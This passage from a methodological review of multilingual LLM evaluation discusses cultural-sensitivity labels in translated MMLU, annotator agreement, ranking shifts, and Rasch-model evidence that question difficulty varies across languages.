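At least three people reviewed each question, and a majority vote decided its label. Questions that need any of the three kinds of knowledge are labeled culturally sensitive, and the rest culturally agnostic. The culturally sensitive group has 792 questions, or 28% of the total. Singh and colleagues then applied the labels to the same questions in 41 other languages.

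Of the questions labelled "culturally sensitive" that have a culture tag, 86.5% concern Western culture, mostly that of the United States. In translated MMLU, the label therefore marks the questions most tied to the original content rather than to the reader's culture, whereas in the Danish citizenship tests it marks questions about Denmark. Translation may also make a label inaccurate. For example, if a Danish translator renders "Mom & Pop" as "family-owned", the question no longer requires knowledge of any American idiom.

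Annotators agreed well on clear cases and were unanimous about anatomy, but they agreed poorly on American history and least on a set of moral scenarios. Global-MMLU Lite, a balanced selection of 400 questions, leaves out subjects where every question has the same label, so a larger share of its questions are difficult to label. *Gold vs. Translation* reports that annotators agreed unanimously on the type of knowledge for only 36% of the 400. The team also had three native speakers label each of 500 questions from the native tests as sensitive or agnostic. All three agreed on 65% of the Norwegian questions and 91% of the Estonian ones. GPT-5.2 labelled the remaining questions. It matched the human majority on 90.6% of the 500, but found only 62% of the sensitive questions in a held-out part of Global-MMLU Lite. This suggests that American assumptions in an English exam are easier to overlook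 than local assumptions in a native exam.

### Rankings on the sensitive questions

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on all 2,850 questions and again on each group. They report average shifts of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones, and recommend reporting the two groups separately. These figures are totals for all 14 models in a language, so a shift of 7.3 positions is about half a place per model.

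Some of the difference between the groups also comes from their sizes. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so their model ranking is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive group is smaller, so its ranking is noisier. *Gold vs. Translation* compared equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions and found rank correlations of .91 to .94 between the two groups, but it also tested a wider range of model sizes, which makes high correlations more likely.

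Subject matter is another likely cause of the shifts. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and maths make up 3% and 45%. The smaller Qwen 2.5 model fell three places on the sensitive questions in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. But both it and the larger model also fell one place in English, so translation can't be the whole cause. A model that is relatively weak in history and philosophy would drop in rank on the sensitive questions regardless of its cultural knowledge.

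On the full set, models scored higher on average on sensitive questions than on agnostic ones. On Global-MMLU Lite, where both groups have similar mixes of subjects, they scored lower on the sensitive questions. The direction of the content effect therefore depended on the subjects in each group.

The main weakness of labelling questions after the fact is that, unlike an entity swap, it compares different questions, which may differ in subject, length and difficulty as well as in culture. But labels work for questions that no swap could handle, such as one about American voters, which can't be moved to Denmark without changing the answer. Labels also avoid the garbled sentences that automatic swaps produce.

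A researcher can remove part of the problem by subtracting the difference between the two groups in English, as Alhanai and colleagues did with their ratings of cultural fit. The remaining difference could still come from translation, since humanities questions are the longest in MMLU and give a translator more chances to make mistakes.

### Same ranking, wrong difficulty

A ranking compares models within one language. To estimate how hard a language is for a model, a researcher has to compare that model's scores between languages, and a test can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose three models would score 80%, 70% and 60% on well-translated exams in both Danish and Estonian, but the Danish translation has more errors:

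| Score on the translated exam, % | Danish | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 72 | 79 |
| **Model B** | 62 | 69 |
| **Model C** | 52 | 59 |

Both exams rank the models correctly, so a developer could use either one to choose a model. But Danish looks 7 points harder than Estonian even though the models know the two languages equally well, so a developer deciding which language needs more training data would wrongly pick Danish.

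Real translation errors similarly lower scores but, as Thellmann and colleagues found, hardly change the ranking of the models. Hupkes and Bogoychev also got the same ranking of models from local and translated questions, but a different ranking of languages by difficulty.

The difficulty of individual questions can also differ between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran over 100 small open models on MGSM and part of Global-MMLU and used a Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty separately in each language. To put two languages on the same scale, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They then checked whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English.

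On average, 31.8% of the Global-MMLU questions they checked had shifted significantly, as had 48.3% of those in MGSM. In Swahili, the share for Global-MMLU was 69%. The average shares for the whole tests would be lower, perhaps 24% for Global-MMLU and 36% for MGSM, because the anchors were the most stable questions. The average shift on Global-MMLU was 1.5 in log-odds, enough to change a model's chance of a right answer from 50% to 82% or 18%. Even so, when Dhar and colleagues picked half the questions by their difficulty in one language and scored the models on that half in another, the models ranked much as they did on the full test. Typical correlations were .88 for Global-MMLU and .95 for MGSM.

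These shifts contradict an assumption of *The Masked Advantage*, which also used a Rasch model and treated each question as equally hard in every language. The shifts may cancel out in an average over many questions if they go equally in both directions, but not if translation makes most questions harder. The anchors can't be used to detect this, because an error that made every Swahili question harder by the same amount would affect them too, and the method would attribute the added difficulty to the models being weaker in Swahili.
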